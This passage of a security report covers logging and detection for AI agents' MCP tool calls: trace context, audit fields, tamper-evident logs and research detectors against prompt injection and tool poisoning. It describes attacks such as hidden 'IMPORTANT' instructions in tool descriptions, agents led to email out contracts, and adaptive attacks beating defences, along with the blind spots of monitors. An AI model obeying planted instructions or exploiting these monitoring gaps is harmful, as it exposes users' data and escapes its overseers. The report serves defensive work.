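The deprecation therefore costs investigators very little, since the old messages rarely held what they needed.

### How trace context joins the records

OpenTelemetry describes work in *spans*, each of which records the start, end and some details of one operation, such as a tool call. A *trace* is the tree of spans that belong to one task. The tree can only be built if each program passes *trace context* to the next one, which identifies the trace and span that a request came from.

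In MCP, trace context travels in the request's `_meta` block. Model Context Protocol gives this example in its proposal for the feature:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

Hyphens separate the four parts of the value:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `00` | Version of the format |
| `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | Trace ID, which stays the same for the whole task |
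| `00f067aa0ba902b7` | ID of the span that sent this request |
| `01` | A flag showing that the sender is recording the trace |

Suppose a host creates the trace ID and its client sends a tool call. The gateway records its own span with the host's span as the parent. It puts its span ID in the third part of `traceparent` and forwards the request. The server does the same for any request it makes. All the entries share a trace ID, and the parent IDs show which operation caused which.

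The method works over stdio as well as Streamable HTTP because the identifiers are in the message and not in a web header, as the monitoring company OpenObserve points out. Several development kits already worked this way before the revision. The proposal standardized the key names because a trace would split in two if one kit wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` while another looked for `traceparent`.

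The proposal also covers `tracestate`, for data particular tracing products need, and `baggage`, for labels a company chooses. A careless developer could put a user's email address in `baggage` and send it to every outside server the agent calls.

Trace IDs only partly replace the session IDs that the July revision removed. A session ID grouped one client's calls to one server, while a trace ID can link calls to several servers, which is more useful to an investigator. However, a host may start a new trace for every prompt. A conversation with 12 prompts would then have 12 trace IDs, so the host also needs to record an ID for the conversation.

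Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow requests, but if a company keeps 10% of its traces, there is a 90% chance that the call an investigator needs is missing. Records of tool calls should be exempt from sampling.

Trace context also doesn't prove who sent a request. The format contains no signature or secret, so any program can invent or copy a trace ID. A hijacked agent could attach its calls to somebody else's task. NSA warns that MCP doesn't check the integrity of messages and lets implementers decide whether to tie a session to an identity. It recommends signing sensitive messages and giving them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them. At a minimum, the identity in the log should come from the credential that the gateway checked, so that the trace ID is needed only to find related entries.

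### OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing

Two programs that both use OpenTelemetry can still give the same field different names, which the project's conventions are meant to prevent. The database company Greptime (2026) explains that the older conventions had spans for web requests and database queries but none for running an agent. The newer ones cover creating and running agents, executing tools, and MCP requests.

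OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists fields such as `mcp.method.name` for the type of request and `mcp.resource.uri` for the address of a resource. The tool's name goes in the more general `gen_ai.tool.name` field. According to OpenObserve, OpenTelemetry's conventions don't define `mcp.tool.name`, the name a developer might guess.

OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that they had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, still described them as unstable on 8 October. Fngi warns that when an update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name can lose data without showing an error. A detection rule could miss data in the same way, and the team might take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing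 is wrong. Fngi recommends translating field names into one fixed set before storing the data, and checking regularly that all the expected data still arrives.

Agent software also has to produce the spans. Some already does, including a Go package described in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), which passes trace context through `_meta`. But adding support to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

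OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording message content, including the arguments of tool calls, opt-in. This is sensible for a system that many engineers can search, but if a company turns on tracing without changing this default, an investigator may see which tool an agent called without seeing the arguments it passed.

### A minimum record

OWASP's *MCP08:2025*, the entry on "Lack of Audit and Telemetry" in its list of MCP risks, lists seven essential log fields: the time, the agent, the session, the tool, the parameters, a summary of the response and, where there is one, the user. The NSA asks for the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result (a short code calculated from the result, which changes if the result changes). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*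 (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, calls for results in a form that people can read.

Together with trace context, this guidance suggests the following record for each tool call:

| Field | What to record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end, in UTC | OWASP |
| Person | The verified user, or the owner of an unattended job | OWASP, NSA |
| Agent | An ID that the company issued, and the self-reported client name | OWASP |
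| Account | The account that the call used in the application | NSA |
| Conversation | The host's ID for the conversation or job | OWASP's session field |
| Trace | Trace ID, span ID and parent span ID | MCP trace context |
| Tool | Server, tool name, and versions of the server and the tool's definition | OWASP |
| Arguments | The exact values, or a protected form of them | OWASP, NSA |
| Decision | Allowed or refused, by which rule, and any human approval | NSA |
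| Result | Success or error, a short summary and a hash of the full result | OWASP, NSA |
| Source | Network address and relevant web headers | NSA |

Refused calls need a record too, because an agent that suddenly tries ten forbidden tools may be following planted instructions. OWASP's user field is optional, which makes sense for a scheduled job, but the record should still name whoever set up the job. The summary of the result should come from ordinary code that counts the records and lists their IDs, because a language model may leave out important details.

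A gateway can record most of these fields for calls to remote servers. It should save an entry before forwarding each call and add the result afterwards, so that a crash in between still leaves evidence of the attempt.

### One tool call in four logs

Suppose Maria asks her assistant when Ana's contract renews, and the assistant calls `find_customer` through the company's gateway on 3 November. All the values below are invented, and the long identifiers are shortened:

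| | Host | Gateway | MCP server | Customer database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 09:14:06.212 | 09:14:06.240 | 09:14:06.251 | 09:14:06 |
| Person | `maria` | `maria@company.example` | – | – |
| Agent | `sales-assistant` | `agent-117` | – | – |
| Prompt | "When does Ana's contract renew?" | – | – | – |
| Tool | `find_customer` | `find_customer` | `find_customer` | – |
| Email argument | `ana@example.com` | Keyed hash `5d20…` | Keyed hash `5d20…` | – |
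| Decision | – | Allowed by `support-read` | – | – |
| Account | – | `svc-crm` | `svc-crm` | `svc-crm` |
| Result | "Renews 30 November" | 1 record, hash `e81c…` | Customer 40817 | Read customer 40817 |
| Trace ID | `7c1e…` | `7c1e…` | `7c1e…` | – |
| Span ID | `3f9a…` | `91d0…` | `c60b…` | – |
| Parent span | – | `3f9a…` | `91d0…` | – |
| Database request | – | – | `req-88213` | `req-88213` |

Ana later asks who looked at her record. The database entry shows only a request ID and the service account `svc-crm`, which many people's agents share. The request ID leads to the server's entry, and the trace ID there leads to the gateway's entry, which identifies Maria and her agent from credentials the gateway checked. The host's log contains Maria's question.

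The link between the server's records and the database's is the easiest to lose. Model Context Protocol says that a trace can continue into the next system the server calls, but only if that system records the trace ID, and many business applications have no field for it. Here the server saved the database's request ID instead. Without it, the investigator would have to match the records by customer number and time, which might not be enough if several agents looked up Ana in the same minute.

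Independent logs also help when one of them is wrong. Suppose an attacker controls the MCP server and, when Maria's lookup arrives, also reads 200 other customers' records. The host and gateway entries would look the same as for a normal lookup, and the server could leave the extra reads out of its own log. The database log would show 201 reads, 200 of which match no tool call.

The investigator still can't fully tell from the logs why the model chose the tool. If hidden instructions in an earlier email had prompted the lookup, the investigator would need the whole conversation to find them, and even that wouldn't show how much they influenced the model's choice.

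OWASP recommends regular drills to check that investigators can reconstruct events. A company could pick a database entry at random and time how long it takes someone to identify the person and the prompt behind it. The drill would quickly reveal a server that drops the trace ID.

### Full arguments or hashes

A tool call's full arguments are often the only way to tell whether it was harmful. A hash of an `execute_sql` query, for instance, doesn't show whether the call read a row or deleted a table. But logging every argument copies much of the company's sensitive data into logs that more people can usually search than the original database.

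Ordinary hashes reduce this exposure less than they seem to. If the log contains an ordinary hash of Ana's email address, anyone with a list of 200,000 customer email addresses can use a laptop to hash them all in about a second and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key is secret, because nobody can calculate the hash without the key.

With a keyed hash, an investigator who has the key can check whether an agent looked up Ana, but can't read off the names of everyone it looked up. Small differences in the text, such as a capital letter in the address, also produce a different hash unless the software standardises the text first.

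OWASP recommends masking or tokenising identifiers and encrypting confidential fields. It also considers it a weakness when a company suppresses logs too broadly because of privacy concerns. The best approach for most companies is probably to treat each field separately. The log can show the type of operation and the number of records in plain text, use a keyed hash for the customer's identity, and leave out passwords and tokens. For high-risk tools such as `execute_sql`, the company can keep an encrypted copy of the full arguments that only investigators can open.

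### Retention and personal data

OWASP gives the payment card industry's security standard, which requires logs to be kept for at least one year, as an example of a retention rule. Long retention helps with slow leaks. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a compromised healthcare agent exports small amounts of patient data through legitimate tool calls, and nobody notices for months. If the organization keeps logs for only 30 days, most of the evidence is gone by the time anyone notices.

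The argument for deleting the records sooner is that they describe employees' work as well as customers' data, and they become more attractive to thieves as they accumulate. They also take up a lot of space. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents' long reasoning and large contexts produce big, repetitive logs that are hard to extract useful information from.

These considerations apply to different parts of the record. The time, person, agent, tool and decision take little space and are enough to establish the extent of an incident, so a company could keep them for a year or more. It could delete prompts, full tool arguments and full results after perhaps 30 to 90 days, unless an investigation needs them. That would leave less evidence about a slow leak, but investigators would still know which calls to ask about.

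### Tamper evidence

An attacker with administrator rights may try to edit the logs. One defence is to calculate each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes record 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

With an ordinary hash function, an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash. A keyed function such as HMAC, which OWASP mentions, prevents this if the key is kept on another machine. An attacker could also delete the newest entries, leaving a shorter log that is still consistent, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere else.

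OWASP also recommends storing logs where entries can be added but not changed, and requiring two people to approve any deletion. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents should have no write access to logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them. By this standard, the gateway's log is better evidence than the host's, because the host's log is often stored on a laptop where the agent may be able to edit it.

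The main objection to unchangeable storage is that it makes mistakes permanent. If a developer accidentally logs customers' medical details, the company may have a legal duty to delete them and no way to do so. Encrypting each customer's data with a separate key can solve this, because destroying the key makes the data unreadable without changing the log, but the company then has to manage thousands of keys. A smaller company would get much of the benefit of unchangeable storage by sending its logs promptly to a separate account with different administrators.

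These methods cannot correct false entries or fill in missing ones. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a developer turns off telemetry for a "testing session" and uses the agent to extract pricing data. The remaining log would pass every integrity check. An alert that fires when a busy agent stops producing entries would be more likely to catch this.

### The agent's own identity or the user's

If an agent uses Maria's account, the application limits it to the records she may see and names her in the audit log. The company doesn't have to create new accounts or permissions. But nobody can tell from the log whether Maria or her agent acted, and the agent gets all of her access even if it needs only a little. The NSA describes an example of this excessive access in GitHub's MCP server, which acted with the user's blanket permission, so malicious or compromised tools could read private code repositories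 and publish their content in public ones.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys. The company can then restrict an agent or switch it off without locking out its user, and the application's log shows that software made the call. However, the company has more accounts to manage. An agent that serves a whole department may also need broader access than any one employee has, so someone could use it to obtain records they aren't allowed to see, and the application's log would record only the agent's identity.

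When an AI agent works on a person's behalf, it is better to record both identities and allow only what both are permitted to do. An application can enforce this itself if it accepts a token that names both. Otherwise, the gateway has to enforce it. An unattended job is simpler because it can have its own account with narrow permissions and a named owner.

A tool call needs a longer record when one agent delegates work to another. If Maria's assistant asks a research agent to find Ana's contract, and the research agent calls the tool, the entry should list Maria, her assistant and the research agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording this chain of permissions and giving each delegation an expiry time, so that the research agent can't keep using Maria's access after it has found the contract.

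## Detection rules over tool-call records

A tool-call record helps an investigator who already knows that something has gone wrong. To find out in the first place, a company can send its records to a SIEM and write detection rules for them. Security vendors and researchers have proposed three kinds of rule for MCP:

| Kind of rule | Example | Fields it needs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
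| Fixed condition | The gateway refuses ten calls by one agent within five minutes | Time, agent, tool, decision or error | Hijacked access, and an unregistered tool if the rule compares server names with the registry |
| Departure from a baseline | A support agent that normally reads one record at a time retrieves 5,000 | Agent, tool, size of the result, several weeks of history | Hijacked access, and sometimes an unregistered server that appears for the first time |
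| Sequence | An agent reads a salary file, then emails an outside address | Conversation or trace ID, order of calls, arguments, a label for what each tool does | Hijacked access |

These rules do little to detect AI decisions that aren't marked as such. Maria's Zapier workflow leaves no tool-call record to search, and any record that does exist already shows that an agent made the call. An unregistered server can trigger an alert only if a gateway or another system logs its calls.

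### Fixed conditions

Datadog and Splunk, which both sell SIEM products, have published example detection rules for MCP. *MCP security risks*, Mooney's article for Datadog, recommends watching for a rise in calls that return the HTTP error codes 401 or 500. Hidden instructions might cause such a rise by, for instance, making a model repeatedly request a restricted file. Datadog's rule compares the number of errors with the usual number, but a fixed limit is simpler and works from the first day.

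A company that copies this rule should probably add code 403, which servers commonly return when they have identified the caller but refuse the request. The rule should also check the error flag in each tool's result, because an MCP server can report a failed tool call inside a web response marked as successful.

Another fixed condition is a changed tool description. In *tool poisoning*, an attacker hides instructions in a description, which the model reads when it chooses a tool. Mooney suggests looking for new instructions inside an "IMPORTANT" tag, a common pattern in these attacks. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that the client store a hash of each description when it first registers the tool and alert on any change. This broader rule also catches attacks with different wording, but it fires whenever a developer corrects a typo. Neither rule detects a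 description that was malicious from the start, or an attack that changes only the server's code, as happened with `postmark-mcp`.

Splunk has a standalone add-on that splits MCP messages into searchable fields. Splunk's *When AI Tools Turn Against You* gives one search for sensitive terms in the `patterns` argument of a file-search tool and another for database queries that try to raise a user's privileges. The first search would also match an engineer's agent looking for the code that loads an API key.

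Fixed conditions work best when the harmful content has a recognisable form. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to monitor its coding agents. One part searches prompts for text that looks like a password or access key, and can block the prompt before it reaches the agent. It flagged 212 different possible credentials in hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 of them were real.

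### Departures from a baseline

A baseline rule learns what is normal and alerts on exceptions. In Datadog's main example, the rule counts the tool calls to one MCP server and alerts when the number differs from typical use. In a second example, the rule learns the usual form of an argument. If searches of a ticket system normally combine a status with a severity, a search that also contains a shell command will stand out, even if nobody has written a rule for that command.

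An agent's normal behaviour can change for harmless reasons, such as a new project or a new model, and a new agent has no history. Mooney recommends ignoring test environments, where unusual activity is routine, and including the user, server and query in each alert so that an analyst can judge it quickly.

Some evidence suggests that baselines are poor at finding manipulated agents. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested baseline detectors on artificial work sessions for 12 fictional users, built from AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks and attacks. The detectors learned how often each tool appeared, how much the arguments varied and how the calls were spaced. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless calls raised an alarm, they caught between 7% and 12% of the calls that planted instructions had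 caused, compared with 5% for random guessing.

The same detectors did somewhat better when a different person took over the session, catching 12% to 24% of that person's calls. This makes sense because an intruder brings a new pattern of work, while a manipulated agent may make only one or two odd calls in an otherwise ordinary day. A baseline is probably more useful against thefts like the one through Drift, where the attacker's network address and the bulk export were both new.

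### Sequences

Some attacks consist of calls that each look normal. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a proxy that reads every call and response and assigns each call to one of six stages of an attack, from exploring the available tools to sending data out. A hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a series of observations, would choose the stage. Rules would then check the last ten calls. One rule would block a call that sends data out if the data came from a sensitive read up to five calls earlier.

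Besides checking the order of the calls, this rule has to detect when text from one tool's result reappears in another tool's arguments. A log that holds only a hash of each full result can't show that one line of a file later appeared in an email, so the gateway would have to make the comparison before it discards the text.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker uses a banking agent to check the balance, list the payees, add a new payee and transfer money. ChainWatch would raise a critical alert at the transfer, but a customer who asks the agent to pay a new plumber could produce the same four calls. Narayan and colleagues designed the rules around patterns that they say do not appear in harmless work, but they have not measured how often the rules raise false alarms. ChainWatch is a design, and they traced five known attacks through it by hand because they found no dataset of labelled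 multi-step sessions to test it on.

Because the window is only ten calls long, the rule also can't connect a file an agent reads on Monday with an email it sends on Thursday.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate rule can produce mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and it applies equally to tool calls.

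Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A rule detects 99% of harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. (These numbers are illustrative.) The share of alerts that are true is:

(10 × 0.99) / (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001) = 9.9 / 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

Each day, about 10 true alerts arrive among about 1,000 false ones. If each takes an analyst ten minutes, the company needs 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts to review a day's alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

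It is often easier to apply the rule to fewer calls. Suppose 20,000 of the calls go to sensitive tools, which can send data outside, change records or run commands, and that these include 8 of the 10 harmful calls. The company could narrow the rule further to sensitive calls that an agent makes after reading text from outside the company:

| Calls the rule examines | Number a day | Harmful calls among them | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
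|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Sensitive tools | 20,000 | 8 | 7.9 | 20 | 28% |
| Sensitive tools, after outside text | 2,000 | 7 | 6.9 | 2 | 78% |

One analyst could handle the alerts in either of the last two rows, but the rule skips two or three of the harmful calls. The table also uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1% throughout, although sensitive tools may have more varied arguments than simple lookups. If the rate for sensitive tools were 1%, the second row would have 200 false alerts, and only about 4% of its alerts would be true.

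Datadog also recommends combining signals, for example a surge in calls followed by unusual queries. If two rules each had the accuracy above and their errors were independent, alerting only when both matched would leave about one false alert a day and still catch 98% of the harmful calls. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a new project can cause both a surge and unusual queries.

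Uber's results are better than the 1% in this example. Of the alerts that reached its analysts, 34% were true, 17% were accurate but came from harmless activity, mostly Uber's own security testing, and 49% were false. Many of the false ones came from long sessions in which an agent analysed a large codebase. The true alerts were most often exposed credentials, which are much more common than attacks, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the system would detect a hijacked agent. Li and colleagues don't report how many alerts there were or how many attacks the system missed.

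### When a harmful call matches a permitted one

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send Ana's contract to Ana's new private address, and the assistant calls `send_email` with the contract attached. Now suppose Maria asks only for a summary of her inbox, but a message there contains hidden instructions to send the contract to the same address, which in this case belongs to somebody else, and the assistant follows them. Both tool-call records contain the same person, agent, account, tool, arguments and result, so no rule that reads only those fields can distinguish the two calls. Splunk acknowledges that a malicious instruction can be identical to a harmless one.

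The difference lies in the conversation, so one solution is to compare each call with what the user asked for. Shavit, who works for the identity-security company Silverfort, tested a system that does this:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model turns the user's request into a plan. The plan lists the tools the task should need, limits on their arguments and any necessary order.
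2. Ordinary code checks each call against the plan, which takes a few millionths of a second.
3. A second model can review the calls that fail the check. It never receives the tools' results, so instructions hidden there can't reach it directly.

In the second version of Maria's example, the plan for summarising an inbox would not include `send_email`, so the check would stop the call. In the artificial work sessions, this kind of check caught 76% of the calls caused by planted instructions, while the baselines caught 7% to 12% at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

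The full check interferes with a lot of legitimate work. On recorded runs of a 2024 model, it reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. A looser version ignored the order of the calls and exempted tools that only read the user's own data. It blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and flagged a quarter, while 4.3% of attacks still reached a harmful step. The exemption let no additional attacks reach that step, which supports concentrating on sensitive tools.

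These estimates come from recordings and assume that the agent doesn't find another route after a block. Shavit also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, live, but it didn't follow the planted instructions in any of the 20 runs, so there were no successful attacks to prevent. The benefit for current agents is therefore unknown.

### Finding the text that caused the call

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) is designed to detect tool poisoning by looking inside the model for what caused a tool call. It uses *attention*, the weights that a language model gives to earlier pieces of text as it produces the next one. When the model writes a tool call, MindGuard first removes certain words that attract attention regardless of their meaning. It then adds up the squared attention that the call's name and arguments give to the user's request, to each tool's description and to earlier results.

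A normal call should depend mainly on the user's request and the description of the tool that the model called. MindGuard therefore calculates a ratio for every other tool:

influence of the other tool's description / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool's description)

Suppose a user asks for a new folder, and the description of an unrelated tool contains an instruction to read a secret key file first. The model then calls a legitimate file-reading tool, and a tool-call log would show only an ordinary file read. If the unrelated description has an invented influence of 0.6, the request 0.2 and the file tool's description 0.3, the ratio of the first to the sum of the other two is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would flag the call and name the unrelated tool as the source.

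The researchers tested MindGuard on five downloadable models, two of them in two modes. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks poisoned calls above harmless ones, was 94% to 99% when the harmless examples contained no poisoned descriptions, and 82% to 98% when they contained one that had not affected the call. MindGuard identified the correct source for at least 95% of the poisoned calls it detected. It added less than a second to each call.

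MindGuard detected 91% of 68 poisoned calls with the model Qwen3-8B at the 0.9 threshold. It raised false alarms on 0.9% of harmless calls with a poisoned description present, and on none of the 479 without one. The 95% confidence interval for the latter rate still extends to about 0.8%, which would mean more than 7,000 false alerts in a million calls.

MindGuard needs the model's internal attention weights, so a company that uses Claude or GPT through a web service can't run it. The model's provider could run it, and so could a company that hosts an open model. MindGuard also wouldn't detect a server like `postmark-mcp`, where the model makes a correct tool call and the server's code does the harm. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to influence the model without attracting the model's attention, but they did not test attacks designed to evade the detector.

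Nobody appears to have repeated the MindGuard experiments independently. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) come closest with a critical reading of the published figures. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, they point out that the headline range comes from the easier set of harmless examples.

AttriGuard, a 2026 system with a similar aim, works without access to the model's internals. When an agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns the step with the outside text rewritten to weaken any instructions but keep the facts. If the agent no longer proposes essentially the same call, the outside text probably caused the original call, and AttriGuard blocks it. AttriGuard's scores are not comparable with MindGuard's because its tests covered instructions in tool results, while MindGuard's covered instructions in tool descriptions.

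In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested their defence on two models, and no standard attack succeeded in the main comparison. They then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and let it refine its text up to 200 times in each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. An earlier defence, MELON, checks whether a tool call persists when the user's request is removed. It had also stopped every standard attack on this sample with Gemini, but the refined attacks beat it in 82% of cases. A defence's score against a fixed list of attacks can therefore greatly overstate how well it resists an attacker who adapts to it.

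Running each step again is slow. The average Gemini task took 32 seconds with AttriGuard and 11 without it. The method also can't help when outside text is supposed to decide what the agent does. If a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, a malicious item in the file causes a tool call in the same way as a genuine one. The AttriGuard paper excludes such cases.

Similar methods can help after an incident. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step of a recorded run and reruns the rest to see whether the outcome changes. It cites a benchmark on which the best method identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. In a case study in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), another method identified the sentence, planted in an email, that had made an agent send out private data. An investigator can use these methods only if the company has kept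 the conversation as well as the tool calls.

### How realistic the tests are

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares detectors that receive different amounts of information from tool-call logs. Its main dataset had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed the tools' inputs, outputs or both. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a random attacked session gets a higher score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork. A detector that received only the tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of each response scored 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, the same kind of detector scored 0.92, and a simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975.

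This is a serious drawback of storing only hashes. A company that wants to protect personal data could run the detector on the full text at the gateway and then store only the hashes.

The decision-tree method still flagged 7% of harmless sessions, which would be about 700 false alerts a day at Uber's volume of 10,000 daily sessions. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, it found 64% of attacks and flagged 27% of harmless sessions. In one test, a neural network detected 37% of attacks that changed only a tool's input, which were the hardest to find.

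Zavrak also found that results were inflated when the same tasks appeared in both training and test data. The AUROC of the detector without text rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because it had learned which tools belonged to which task. Even with the tasks kept separate, all the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so the detector may partly have learned that model's writing style.

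Uber's researchers built a benchmark of 302 tasks based on their experience with real agents, with 133 MCP servers and an average of 28.5 tool calls per task. Their system found 28 of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three other detectors found between 8 and 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. Uber's system did raise false alerts in production, so its true false-alarm rate is above zero. The benchmark result is compatible with a rate of up to 1.4%, which would mean 140 false alerts a day at Uber's volume.

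A detector's false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a positive. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own detector, which can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. Its false-positive rate was 1.5% when they counted only blocked requests and 11.7% when they also counted referrals. The detector referred 68.5% of all test requests to a person, so a buyer who read only the lower rate would badly underestimate the amount of human review needed.

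Most tests also contain far more attacks than a company normally faces. *AegisMCP* (2025) tested a detector for home devices on artificial traffic in which 10% of the activity was malicious by default. At that rate, 99% of the alerts from the rule in the base-rate example would be true, instead of 1%.

As with endpoint scans, a company can learn its own false-alarm rate from a silent trial. To estimate how many attacks a rule misses, it also has to stage attacks, using invented data and the tools its agents actually have.
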